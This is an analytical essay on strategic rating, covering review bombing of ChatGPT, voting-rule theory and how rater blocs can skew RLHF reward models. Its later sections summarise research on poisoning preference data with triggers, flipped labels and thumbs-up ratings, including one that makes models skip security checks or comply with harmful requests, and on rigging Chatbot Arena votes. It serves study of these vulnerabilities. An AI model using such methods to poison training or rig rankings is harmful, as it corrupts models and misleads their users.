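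These businesses had only provided a room; they had made no film or game with a political theme. Wirzburger (2026), in *What Review Bombing Tells Us About the Future of Dissent*, argues that for some customers an owner's politics is a good reason to stay away, and that the difference between protest and review bombing is partly a matter of perspective. This argument defends the written review better than the star rating, because a visitor may take the rating as a judgment of the food.

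### One-star reviews of ChatGPT

On Friday 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced a deal to supply its models to the Pentagon for classified work. Anthropic had just lost its Pentagon contract because it refused to let the military use its model for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. According to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, a Reddit post urging people to cancel and delete ChatGPT received 30,000 upvotes.

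*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives daily figures from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's App Store rose by 775% on Saturday, another 100% on Sunday, and 480% on Monday, to just over 5,000. These figures imply about 50 reviews on Friday, 430 on Saturday and 860 on Sunday. The 775% rise that news reports repeated was therefore fewer than 400 additional reviews, compared with more than 4,000 on Monday.

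That makes about 6,300 one-star reviews over the three days. That many would have sharply lowered a small restaurant's score, but they would lower the score of an app with a million ratings and a 4.8-star average by only about 0.02 stars.

No counter-wave of positive reviews appeared in these figures. Five-star reviews fell by 50% over the weekend and by a further 42% on Monday. Lee's figures stop in early March, and the positive wave for *The Last of Us Part II* needed more than a week to become dominant, so ChatGPT's defenders may have posted later. They may also have had less reason to post, because few people are as attached to an app as fans are to a game.

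Many of the raters were probably users, since ChatGPT's uninstalls in the United States nearly quadrupled on the Saturday and only people who had the app could uninstall it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* that people were posting guides to deleting a ChatGPT account and moving to Claude. But Sensor Tower did not match reviewers with the people who uninstalled the app, and some reviewers may have hardly used it.

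OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Monday that the company should not have rushed the announcement and that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* presents this as damage control forced by the reviews. The boycott was under way at the same time, so it is unclear how much the reviews contributed to his change of tone.

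An app-store star rating applies to the whole app and has no prompt or answer attached, so it is not preference data, and a reward model could not learn from it which of two answers people prefer. The episode shows that large numbers of people will use a rating button to protest against an AI company, but it is not evidence that anyone skewed ChatGPT's training.

The same people could have given a thumbs down inside the app, where each rating is attached to a particular conversation. But if someone marked down every answer out of anger at the Pentagon deal, those ratings would do little to make a reward model score one answer above another. To make the model lean politically, protesters would have to mark down some kinds of answer but not others.

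Deleting ChatGPT might affect its preference data more than staying to protest, because people who leave stop giving its answers thumbs up and down. If the people who left in March 2026 leaned one way politically, the remaining raters would lean slightly more the other way, even if nobody rated strategically. Lee's figures cannot show whether this happened, and the number who left for good may have been too small to matter.

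### What outsiders can observe

Researchers outside a platform mostly have to rely on review dates, reviewers' locations, review text and account histories. Dates are usually the most informative. When one-star reviews multiply the day after a news story, the story is very likely the cause, though researchers can't tell from the dates whether anyone organised the response.

An account's history is a weak clue to review bombing, since most people who review on Metacritic do so only once. Cantone and Tomaselli also found that people's first reviews are more extreme than their later ones, so it is not unusual for an ordinary visitor to leave just one review with a score of zero or ten.

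*Picketing the Virtual Storefront* examines two political disputes on Yelp in the summer of 2018, in which reviewers adapted their text to the site's rules. On Steam, a review's text sometimes contradicts its vote. Ribeiro quotes a player who recommended *Total War: ROME II* while attacking its developer for adding more female generals. Ribeiro thinks players do this to get a protest past Steam's moderation, though this player may also have liked the game and hated the update.

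None of these records shows what a rater intended. A customer of an Ohio bar might give it one star because the event made her feel unwelcome, and a stranger might do the same to punish the owner. The records also don't usually show whether the rater had used the product. Steam is the exception because it publishes each reviewer's hours of play.

Steam also offers the best chance of estimating what a score would have been without the campaign, because most of its review bombs began long after release and can be compared with earlier reviews. For about four fifths of the targeted games, fewer than 20% of reviews were negative outside the episodes. During the episodes, more than 50% of the median game's reviews were negative. If a game had not changed, such as one whose developer had only commented on the war in Ukraine, most of that difference is probably due to the protest. *War Thunder*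 had changed, and some of its players would have marked it down even without a campaign, but its earlier score cannot be used to estimate how many.

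## What theory says about raters who push a score

Some of the people who gave *The Last of Us Part II* a 10 admitted they thought it deserved less. On a site that publishes a mean, a 10 is the sensible vote for anyone who wants a higher score. Suppose a game has 999 ratings with a mean of 6, and one more player thinks it deserves an 8. An honest 8 raises the mean by 0.002, and a 10 raises it by 0.004. Either way the mean stays well below 8, so the 10 serves this player better. For the same reason, a player who thinks the game deserves a 5 should give it a 0.

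### Extreme votes under a mean

Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, worked out what happens if everyone reasons this way. They studied public spending, such as how to divide a budget between two kinds of school, but the mathematics also applies to ratings. In their model, each voter has an ideal result and likes other results less the further they are from it. Voting takes no effort, and everyone votes once, at the same time, knowing what the others want.

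They proved that only one result is stable, meaning that no voter could get a result they like better by changing their own vote. Voters whose ideal is above this result all give the maximum, and voters whose ideal is below it all give the minimum. Only someone whose ideal is exactly the stable result may vote in between. With many raters of equal weight and a scale from 0 to 10, the stable score $y$ satisfies

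$$y = 10 \times (\text{share of raters whose ideal is above } y)$$

Suppose 60% of a game's raters want a high score and 40% want a low one, on a scale of 0 to 10. If the larger camp thinks the game deserves an 8 and the smaller camp thinks it deserves a 5, honest ratings average 6.8. If they think it deserves a 10 and a 1, honest ratings average 6.4. Strategic ratings average 6.0 in both cases, because the larger camp gives 10s and the smaller camp gives 0s. The average then depends only on the sizes of the camps, and nobody can tell from it whether the smaller camp found the game mediocre or terrible.

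This holds only if 6.0 lies between the two ideals. If the ideals were 8 and 7, both camps would find 6.0 too low. Some of the smaller camp would raise their ratings until the mean reached 7, the score that camp wanted.

The formula also limits how far a fixed group of raters can move a mean by exaggerating. If the stable score is $y$, at least $y/10$ of the raters have an ideal of $y$ or more, so the honest mean is at least $y^2/10$. Exaggeration therefore cannot move an honest mean of 5 above about 7.1 or, by the same argument in reverse, below about 2.9. This limit does not apply if one camp can bring in new raters.

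### The median and where it fails

A site could remove the reason to exaggerate by publishing the median rating. Suppose five raters want the score to be 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. If they all vote honestly, the median is 5. The rater who wants a 7 cannot raise it by giving a 10, because 7 is already above the median, and giving a 3 would lower it to 4. Economists call a rule strategyproof if an honest vote is at least as good for the voter as any other, whatever the others do.

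Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, gave the median this central role for single-peaked preferences, where each person has one ideal result and likes others less the further they are from it in either direction. The survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) points out that choosing the lowest vote is also strategyproof, as is choosing the vote at any other fixed position in the ranking. A site could publish the rating that a quarter of its raters fall below, and raters would still gain nothing by exaggerating.

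But the median does badly when raters split into two camps. If 60 raters want a 10 and 40 want a 1, the median is 10, the same as if the 40 had not voted. Renault and Trannoy count this as an argument for the mean, because each minority vote still moves the mean. The median can also change abruptly. If 21 more raters give the game a 1, the median drops from 10 to 1, while the mean of the honest ratings drops only from 6.4 to 5.5.

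It also fails when one person can vote several times. In the example with five raters, the one who wants a 7 could open two more accounts and give three 7s, and the median would become 7. Nehama, Todo and Yokoo (2018), in *Manipulation-resistant facility location mechanisms for ZV-line graphs*, call a rule false-name-proof if nobody gains by casting more than one vote. They found rules that are both strategyproof and false-name-proof, but the result can be very far from what almost all the voters want. For example, if the rule is to take the lowest rating, duplicate accounts cannot raise the result and are not needed to lower it, because a single hostile rater can do that alone.

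Voting on several things at once creates a further difficulty. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, had groups of five divide 100 units of money among three projects. The three medians may not add up to 100, so the researchers scaled them up or down until they did. In one of their examples, honest votes have medians of 10, 10 and 60, which scale to 12.5, 12.5 and 75. One voter's ideal is 20, 20 and 60. By voting for 35, 35 and 30, this voter lowers the third median to 30 and leaves the other two at 10, so the scaled result matches the voter's ideal.

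AI answers also differ in several ways at once, such as length, tone and political slant, and raters' preferences about them need not be single-peaked. For example, someone might accept a full answer about abortion or a refusal to answer, but dislike a vague answer.

### A bloc on one contested question

A rater comparing two answers cannot exaggerate in a single choice, because the only options are A and B. But a bloc can still add votes. In the earlier rent-control example, answer A lays out both sides and answer B argues against rent control. Suppose 100 honest raters compare them and 65 choose A.

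Developers train a reward model by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the raters' choices. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives the usual one:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

The sum runs over all $N$ comparisons, and the fraction is the Bradley–Terry probability of the choice the rater made. If all the comparisons concern one pair, with $a$ votes for A and $b$ for B, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the actual share of votes. This gives a simple formula for the score gap:

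$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{a}{b}$$

The gap for the honest votes is ln(65/35), or 0.62. The table shows what happens when a bloc votes for B and counter-raters then vote for A.

| Who votes | Votes for A | Votes for B | Score gap | Share for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest raters only | 65 | 35 | 0.62 | 65.0% |
| With a bloc of 31 | 65 | 66 | −0.02 | 49.6% |
| With a bloc of 60 | 65 | 95 | −0.38 | 40.6% |
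| Bloc of 60 and 60 counter-raters | 125 | 95 | 0.27 | 56.8% |
| Bloc of 60 and 111 counter-raters | 176 | 95 | 0.62 | 64.9% |

A bloc of 31 is enough to make B score higher than A. In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, even the bloc of 60 makes up only 0.06% of the total. But the bloc's influence on this question depends on how many honest raters compared the same answers, so its share of the whole dataset is a poor measure of that influence.

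Adding an equal number of counter-raters makes A the higher-scoring answer again but restores less than half of the original gap, because the two blocs together add an even split of votes, which pulls the total towards 50–50. If each bloc had 600 members, the gap would be only 0.05.

To restore the honest gap, the added votes must favor A over B in the same ratio as the honest votes. Offsetting the bloc's 60 votes for B therefore takes 60 × 65/35, or about 111, votes for A. The same calculation works for a review site where bombers give zeros and counter-raters give tens, because the share of votes for A is a mean of ones and zeros.

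The counter-raters can work out this number only if they know how the honest raters split. If they wrongly believe the honest split was 80–20, they will add 240 votes, and the gap will be 1.17, nearly twice what it should be. To learn the real split, they would need a sample of ratings that neither bloc had touched. A developer who had such a sample could train on it directly, without counter-raters.

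The calculation assumes that everyone compares the same two answers, that each comparison counts equally and that the honest raters don't change their behaviour. It also assumes that the reward model can fit this one pair exactly and that the bloc's members can get to judge the question. Real datasets seldom have 100 judgements of one pair. NVIDIA collected three to five per pair. With three judges, two allies can decide the majority. But paid annotators usually can't choose which pairs they see, so the members of a bloc might never judge the same question.

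### From the score gap to the model's answers

A real reward model learns from many questions at once. Suppose a dataset has ten similar questions about rent control, each with 100 honest comparisons that split 65 to 35 in favor of answers like A, and a bloc adds 60 votes for answers like B on only one of them. If the reward model treated all ten as the same question, it would learn from 650 votes for answers like A and 410 for answers like B. The gap would be 0.46, because the honest votes on the other questions would dilute the bloc's effect. But the gap would be smaller than without the bloc on all ten questions, including the nine where the bloc cast no votes.

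This dilution happens only if honest comparisons push the score the other way. B might differ from A in a way that few other comparisons cover, such as mentioning a minor party favourably. The bloc's votes would then be almost the only evidence about that feature, and the reward model might learn to favour the party in answers on other subjects too.

The next stage of training can enlarge the effect too. If $P_0$ stands for the language model's probabilities before RLHF and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty that keeps it close to them, the best possible trade-off between score and penalty satisfies

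$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{P_0(A)}{P_0(B)} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

If the model starts out equally likely to write A or B and $\beta$ is 1, it ends up choosing them in the same proportions as the raters. It writes A 65% of the time after honest training and 41% of the time after the bloc of 60 has voted. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty is much weaker and the two figures become 99.8% and about 2%, so a modest change in the votes almost completely reverses the model's behaviour. A bloc of ten, too small to change the sign of the gap, would lower the 99.8% only to 97.5%.

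*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) attributes this kind of distortion to the form of the penalty and calls the extreme case "preference collapse". It can happen without a bloc of raters pushing a score, since training on honest ratings also turned a 65% majority into near-certainty.

The score gap alone does not determine how far the model's answers will move. The model's initial preference for A can limit the bloc's effect. If the model was 99 times more likely to write A than B before this training, it would still write A 69% of the time with $\beta$ at 0.1 and a gap of −0.38. Other reward signals that favour A, such as one for accuracy, would also limit the bloc's effect.

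### When a false vote helps

A bloc that really prefers B can vote for it without lying. But with more than two answers, a rater may gain by voting falsely about answers other than their favourite. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model trained on many people's comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, an old voting rule in which an answer's count is the average share of people who prefer it to each of the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

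Suppose a third answer about rent control, C, is so garbled that everyone ranks it last. Of 100 raters, 55 rank A first and B second, and 45 rank B first and A second. Answer A wins 55% of its comparisons with B and all its comparisons with C, so its Borda count is 77.5%. Answer B wins 45% of its comparisons with A and all its comparisons with C, so its count is 72.5% and A comes first.

Now suppose that 11 of B's supporters claim to prefer C, the garbled answer, to A. A then wins only 89% of its comparisons with C, and its count drops to 72%. B comes first, even though nobody has changed a vote between A and B. Someone who checked only the comparisons between those two would find nothing wrong. Ordinary quality control might still catch the liars, because choosing a garbled answer over a good one looks like carelessness.

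The Borda count also takes little account of how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to university. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, even though low-income students need the information badly. These students are a sincere minority with a strong reason to rate strategically. The researchers do not conclude that strong preferences should always get more weight, since catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

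A result in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) seems to lead to the opposite conclusion about lying. They proved that ordinary RLHF on pooled comparisons affects people in the same way, on average, as a lottery that picks a rater at random for each question and gives the answer that rater chose. If raters are decisive, meaning they always choose the answer they prefer, this procedure is strategyproof. A bloc then gets its influence from the number of votes it casts, and its members gain nothing by lying.

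The two results differ because the developer uses the reward model differently in each. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider a developer who looks for the answer with the highest score. If false votes push A out of first place, the model gives B instead. In the lottery, a false vote for C over A makes C more likely when the choice is between those two, so the rater who lied gets more garbled answers. Training with a weak penalty is closer to picking the highest score, so lying can help a rater there even if it would not in the lottery.

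Wojtowicz and colleagues also assume that training questions have the same mix as users' questions, and that people's preferences are weighted sums of a fixed set of features. Raters who aren't decisive have another reason to misreport. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, someone who barely prefers B might honestly choose it 55% of the time, but could raise its score more by choosing it every time.

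### One rater against all the others

Pooling everyone's votes can let large groups outweigh small ones, so some newer methods estimate each rater's preferences separately and then combine them. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that this approach can give a single strategic rater a lot of power. In their model, $k$ raters each judge $n$ pairs that the developer has chosen. An answer's value to a rater is a weighted sum of its known features, and the developer wants the model whose answers have the highest average value to the raters.

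One of their examples has two raters and two features, say, brevity and politeness. The first rater cares only about brevity and the second only about politeness. Answer A scores 1/2 on both features. Answer B scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on politeness. If both raters are honest, A wins with a total value of 1, or 1/2 to each rater, against 3/4 for B.

But the first rater can pretend to dislike politeness as much as they like brevity. A then appears to be worth nothing to this rater, so its total drops to 1/2, while B's total remains 3/4. B wins, and the first rater gets an answer worth 3/4 to them instead of 1/2. The same kind of lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that tries to do the best it can for the worst-off rater.

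In a more extreme example, all the raters but one care mildly about accuracy, and answer A is very accurate. The remaining rater cares only about political slant. Answer B has no accuracy, a trace of the slant and a lot of formal wording, which nobody values. The last rater pretends to value formal wording as strongly as the method allows. Because the method adds up the raters' estimated preferences, this false preference slightly outweighs everyone else's honest ones. B wins, although it is worth almost nothing to anyone, including the liar, who gains only the trace of slant.

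This example depends on the honest raters having preferences so weak that, added together, they count for no more than one rater's maximum. If each of 99 honest raters cared about accuracy as strongly as the method allowed, the liar would lose. The example also concerns methods that estimate each rater's preferences separately. In a pooled dataset where everyone labels the same number of pairs, one rater among 100 supplies only 1% of the votes.

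A developer could choose a strategyproof method, meaning one that makes lying useless, but Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that any such method must do very badly in some cases. They relied on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. Under this theorem, a strategyproof voting rule that doesn't use chance must either let one fixed voter decide everything or choose between only two fixed options.

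The proof treats an election as a training problem with one prompt, where each candidate is a possible answer. A voter's first choice is worth 1 to them, their second choice almost 1 and everything else close to 0. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule, so the theorem applies to it. A later version of the theorem shows that strategyproof rules that use chance can only be random mixtures of the same two kinds.

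Suppose each of 100 raters has a different favourite answer, and all of them like the same second choice almost as much. The second choice is worth almost 100 in total, while each favourite is worth about 1 because only one rater wants it. If one rater decides, even one picked at random, the model gives that rater's favourite and achieves about 1% of the best possible total. A rule that chooses between two fixed answers does no better if nobody wants either of them. With $k$ raters, a strategyproof method can guarantee no more than $1/k$ of the best possible total.

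The researchers avoid this limit by adding assumptions that let them use a median. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, first computes a maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) for each rater, which is the set of weights that best explains that rater's choices, and calculates how uncertain each estimate is. It then takes the median weight for each feature across all raters. Because the estimates are uncertain, it scores each possible model by the worst set of medians consistent with the data and picks the model that scores highest.

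The main assumption is that the developer can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. The model should then have as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one. Only the sign of the median matters, so a rater who wants more politeness cannot get it by exaggerating. The features of real answers are harder to separate, since shortening an answer often removes detail, and making it more one-sided may make it less accurate.

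Even with this assumption, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because an estimate based on a few noisy choices may have the wrong sign. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a rater can gain at most $\kappa\sqrt{d/n}$ by lying, where $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of comparisons per rater, and $\kappa$ is larger when the rater's comparisons give the developer little information about some of the answers a model could give. Quadrupling $n$ would halve this limit.

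The possible loss in quality is on the order of $\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n}$, with a further factor that depends on how well the data cover the best model. More raters ($k$) reduce the first term but increase the second, so doubling the number of raters requires four times as many comparisons from each ($n$) to keep the second term the same. A company could get that many comparisons from paid annotators, but users who occasionally click thumbs-up or thumbs-down would supply far too few.

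The method also requires a record of which comparisons came from the same person, so net votes from a forum would not be enough, and someone with 50 accounts would count as 50 raters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes another approach, in which developers design payments to encourage truthful answers. This may suit paid annotators, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments impractical in many cases, and a volunteer with a political aim may not care about a small reward.

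### What real raters do

These theorems show what a rater could gain in some situation, but not how often raters are in that situation or take advantage of it. Puppe and Rollmann's experiment gives some evidence about this. They recruited 120 people in Karlsruhe and paid each one according to how close their group's result came to the ideal they had been assigned. In some rounds, participants also knew everyone else's ideals.

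When the mean of the votes set the result, participants tended to vote for extremes if this was easy to recognize as the best strategy. Puppe and Rollmann note that this agrees with earlier experiments on simpler budgets, including Marchese and Montefiori's *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting* (2011). Yet only 8 of the 288 group results under the mean matched the equilibrium the researchers had expected. With five voters, one person's mistake changes the result noticeably. Such mistakes would matter less among thousands of raters, as long as they did not all push the result in the same direction.

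Participants voted honestly more often under the scaled median than under the mean, though less often than the researchers had expected. No participant found the manipulation that turns 12.5, 12.5 and 75 into 20, 20 and 60. Laboratory volunteers with a few euros at stake may try less hard than political activists, who can also share instructions. Still, the experiment suggests that people find simple strategies more easily than complicated ones. Anyone in a bloc can follow an instruction to choose whichever answer opposes rent control. They would need to know a good deal about the other answers and the training method to lower A's Borda count with false votes for a garbled answer.

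In theory, a lottery that lets a randomly chosen person decide can lose almost all of the achievable benefit. This worst case requires a small group with very strong preferences and a large majority that weakly prefers the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues looked at how often it occurs in four datasets of people's real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and AI answers (the last with 2,387 annotators). They did not find this pattern in any of the datasets, and the lottery lost only a limited part of the benefit. However, they were not studying a political campaign, and a committed bloc could be the small group that the worst case requires.

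The theorems also take the set of raters as given. In Renault and Trannoy's model everybody votes, because voting takes no time or effort. In practice, one vote among 100,000 changes so little that a person who cared only about the result might not bother. People who do take part may enjoy protesting or want to support their friends, and none of these models predicts how many people will take part.

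A strategyproof method wouldn't prevent recruitment either. If a forum persuaded 60 sincere opponents of rent control to compare answers A and B, their honest votes would change the gap from 0.62 to −0.38.

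## Experiments with poisoned preference data and rigged votes

The calculation for the bloc of 60 treated the reward model as a formula that fits one pair of answers exactly. Researchers have also tested preference poisoning on real models by training a model on poisoned data and comparing it with the same model trained on clean data. Others have added rigged votes to old records from Chatbot Arena (now Arena) and recalculated the ranking.

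The early experiments had simple targets. In 2023, *RLHFPoison* flipped labels so that the trained model would write longer answers. A year later, in *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner and colleagues added poisoned pairs to two datasets to make a model mention a chosen name favourably or unfavourably. Poisoned pairs equal to 1–5% of the original data were enough. One of the datasets was SHP, whose labels come from Reddit votes. Baumgärtner and colleagues put their pairs straight into the data, whereas a bloc on Reddit could attempt something similar by posting replies and voting them up, but would first have to outvote the forum's other readers.

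### Poison with a trigger

Most later experiments use a trigger, a word or phrase in the prompt that switches on the unwanted behaviour. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing may miss the poison. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested this on 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They altered 3% of the pairs in Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons. In each altered pair, they added the trigger to the user's question and had another model rewrite the preferred answer to mention a chosen target (Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration). After training each model with DPO, they measured how much more often it mentioned the target than a model trained on clean data did.

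Results varied widely between models. Mentions of Trump rose by 96 percentage points in Llama-2-7b but by only 2 points in the larger Llama-2-13b. Averaged over the four targets, the rise ranged from under 1 point in one model to 82 points in another. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less in others. Even within a single model, the rise for Tesla ranged from 5 to 97 points depending on the trigger. A developer therefore cannot learn much about its own model from a test on someone else's.

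Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5%. They found that the logarithm of the frequency of mentions rises roughly in a straight line with that share. For Trump in Qwen-1.5-14b, a model with 14 billion parameters, the line is

$$\ln f = 182.4\,r - 5.82$$

where $f$ is the frequency of mentions and $r$ is the poisoned share. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about 6. The formula gives 0.3% with no poison, 1.8% with a poisoned share of 1%, 11% with 2% and 71% with 3%. In Phi-2, a smaller and more resistant model, each additional point multiplies the frequency by only 1.8.

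On this line, a poisoned share of 0.1% raises the frequency only from 0.30% to 0.36%. That increase is too small to support the researchers' conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially. The line also cannot hold for large doses, because the frequency would pass 100% at a poisoned share of about 3.2%.

The effect of flipped labels also depends on the training method. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) flipped the labels on comparisons that contained a trigger, to teach the model to comply with harmful requests. When they used DPO on a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, flipping 2% of the pairs made it comply with every triggered request in their test. When they trained a separate reward model and used RLHF, flipping 5% had no meaningful effect. The RLHF attack worked only if they had already poisoned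 the example answers from which the model learns to follow instructions, and ninety poisoned examples out of 4,500 refusals were enough for that.

A plausible reason is that a reward model can only score answers that the language model writes. If the language model never complies with a harmful request, a reward model that favours compliance has nothing to reward. This protection may be weaker against political slant, because most language models can already write an argument for or against rent control.

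### A user with only prompts and thumbs

The poisoners in these experiments could write directly to the dataset. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) examined what an ordinary user could achieve with prompts and thumbs up or down ratings. They mainly used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO). KTO is a relative of DPO that learns from ratings of single answers, so it suits thumbs up or down ratings better than a method that needs pairs of answers.

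The first experiment gave the poisoner direct access to the data to establish an upper bound on the effect. Of 2,000 training examples, 10% promoted a falsehood, such as the existence of an invented animal. The trained model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice trials and repeated it in 93% of its answers to open questions. Its score on a short test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. Training on ratings can therefore change what a model presents as fact, and a general test may not reveal the change.

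An ordinary user cannot insert an answer into the data, because the model writes all the answers. The user has to write prompts that sometimes lead the model to produce the falsehood, then give those answers a thumbs up. The two small models that the researchers tried produced the falsehood in 47% and 68% of attempts. GPT-5, a much stronger commercial model, did so in 43%, but the researchers could not train it on the resulting ratings.

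With user access only, the effect was smaller and depended heavily on how the researchers measured it. They again used 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned. Before training, Zephyr chose the false statement about the invented animal in 5% of two-option questions. Afterwards it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on how the user had written the prompts. Random guessing would give 50%, so the lower figure may only mean that the model no longer favoured the true statement. False financial news had a stronger effect, raising the rate from 34% to 80.7%. The starting rate was high because small models often make things up when asked vague questions about the markets.

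However, people rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two statements. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions about the animal or the news, the model answered much as it had before training, even with as many as 5,000 examples and up to 40% of them poisoned. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the falsehood appeared in 16% of answers. One user, or even a large bloc, is unlikely to supply half of a big company's ratings.

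Computer code was the exception. The simulated user gave a thumbs up to programs that left out a routine security check. After training on 200 such ratings among 2,000, the model left out the check in 60% of the programs it wrote in response to open requests. The researchers suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new fact. If they are right, political slant may behave more like the code than like the invented animal, because a model doesn't need to learn anything new to stop mentioning one side's arguments. The researchers didn't test this.

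The results were much weaker with DPO. The researchers report 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open ones, and call the effects comparable to those with KTO. That seems overstated, since the multiple-choice figures with KTO were 51% and 65%. The weak result is also surprising, because DPO was easy to poison in the experiments where the poisoner had direct access to the data. Perhaps ratings of answers to contrived prompts carry over less well to ordinary questions under DPO, but one set of runs is not enough to tell.

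No real users took part. The researchers generated the prompts, answers and ratings by program, so they could ensure that every poisoned rating promoted the intended falsehood. They also left out protections that a company might have, such as filters on feedback or other reward signals that penalise false answers. The experiments show that thumbs-up ratings can change a model in this way, but not how often a person could do this to a commercial chatbot.

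### Count or share

When Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned ratings about financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned ratings and much less on their share. According to the researchers, this is because the poisoned ratings all push the model the same way, while ratings on unrelated subjects push it in other directions and so don't cancel them out.

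Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same pattern on a larger scale, though not in preference data. They trained 72 models from scratch on ordinary text mixed with a few poisoned documents designed to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. The models ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

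The researchers repeated the test at a later stage, when a developer trains the model on example answers. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made very little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. A larger dataset would be harder to attack if a poisoner had to control a percentage of it, such as 1%, but it is no safer if a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough, and it may offer more places to insert them. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar attack, so the effect may not last through every later stage.

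A theoretical result seems to conflict with this. In 2025 Nika and colleagues analysed a poisoner who adds preference pairs to a dataset, and found that the number of pairs needed grows in proportion to the size of the original data, so the poisoned share matters. The two findings probably differ because the poisoners have different goals. Clean data almost never contain the trigger, so they don't teach the model how to behave after it. But when a poisoner wants to change a model's behaviour in general, all the honest comparisons counteract the poisoned ones.

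A contested political question falls somewhere between these cases, because only honest ratings of similar answers counteract a bloc of raters. In the test with financial news, the ordinary feedback came from a general-purpose dataset, so it probably contained very little that contradicted the false headlines.

### The fewest labels to flip

An attacker who can read the whole dataset can choose the most useful labels to flip. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) studied how few flips would make DPO training produce a model the attacker has chosen. They used a simplified model in which an answer's probability depends on a weighted sum of fixed features. Each comparison pushes the weights in some direction, and training stops when the pushes balance.

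The researchers proved that flipping a label changes that comparison's push by a fixed amount, whatever the weights are at the time. The poisoner therefore needs a set of flips whose changes add up to cancel the honest data's pull away from the target. If $g$ is that pull, $\beta$ is the strength of DPO's penalty and the features have a length of at most 1, then

$$\text{number of flips} \geq \frac{\lVert g \rVert}{2\beta}$$

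The more strongly the honest comparisons pull against the target, the more labels the poisoner has to flip. Even many flips may not work, because the poisoner can only use comparisons already in the dataset, and the combined effect of flipping them may not be in the right direction.

Yang and colleagues tested two search methods on comparisons from SHP, a dataset drawn from Reddit. They first chose which labels to flip, 7 out of 50 in one test and 10 out of 401 in another. They then defined the target as the result of those flips and checked whether the methods could find them again. Because the researchers chose the number of flips themselves, these figures don't measure how fragile Reddit data are. In the smaller test, both methods recovered all seven flips. This shows that the search works when a small solution exists, but not how many flips a political target would need.

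To use the search method, Reddit voters would need to know which threads a future dataset will include and how all the other comparisons in it came out. Someone who works for a data vendor would be much better placed to know this.

### Rigged votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has published many of its past votes, which lets researchers test an attack without attacking the live site. A rigger who wants to promote one model must first work out which answers it wrote. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that a simple program could recognise a chosen model from its word choice, usually with more than 95% accuracy. They then replayed about 1.7 million votes and added a rigger who voted only when the program detected that model.

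| Change in rank | Rigged votes | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| 4th to 5th | 163 | 10,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th (last) to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The researchers say the attack takes roughly a thousand votes. The attacker must ask many more questions than that because the site chooses which two models answer. If all 129 models are equally likely to be chosen, a given model appears in only about one contest in 65.

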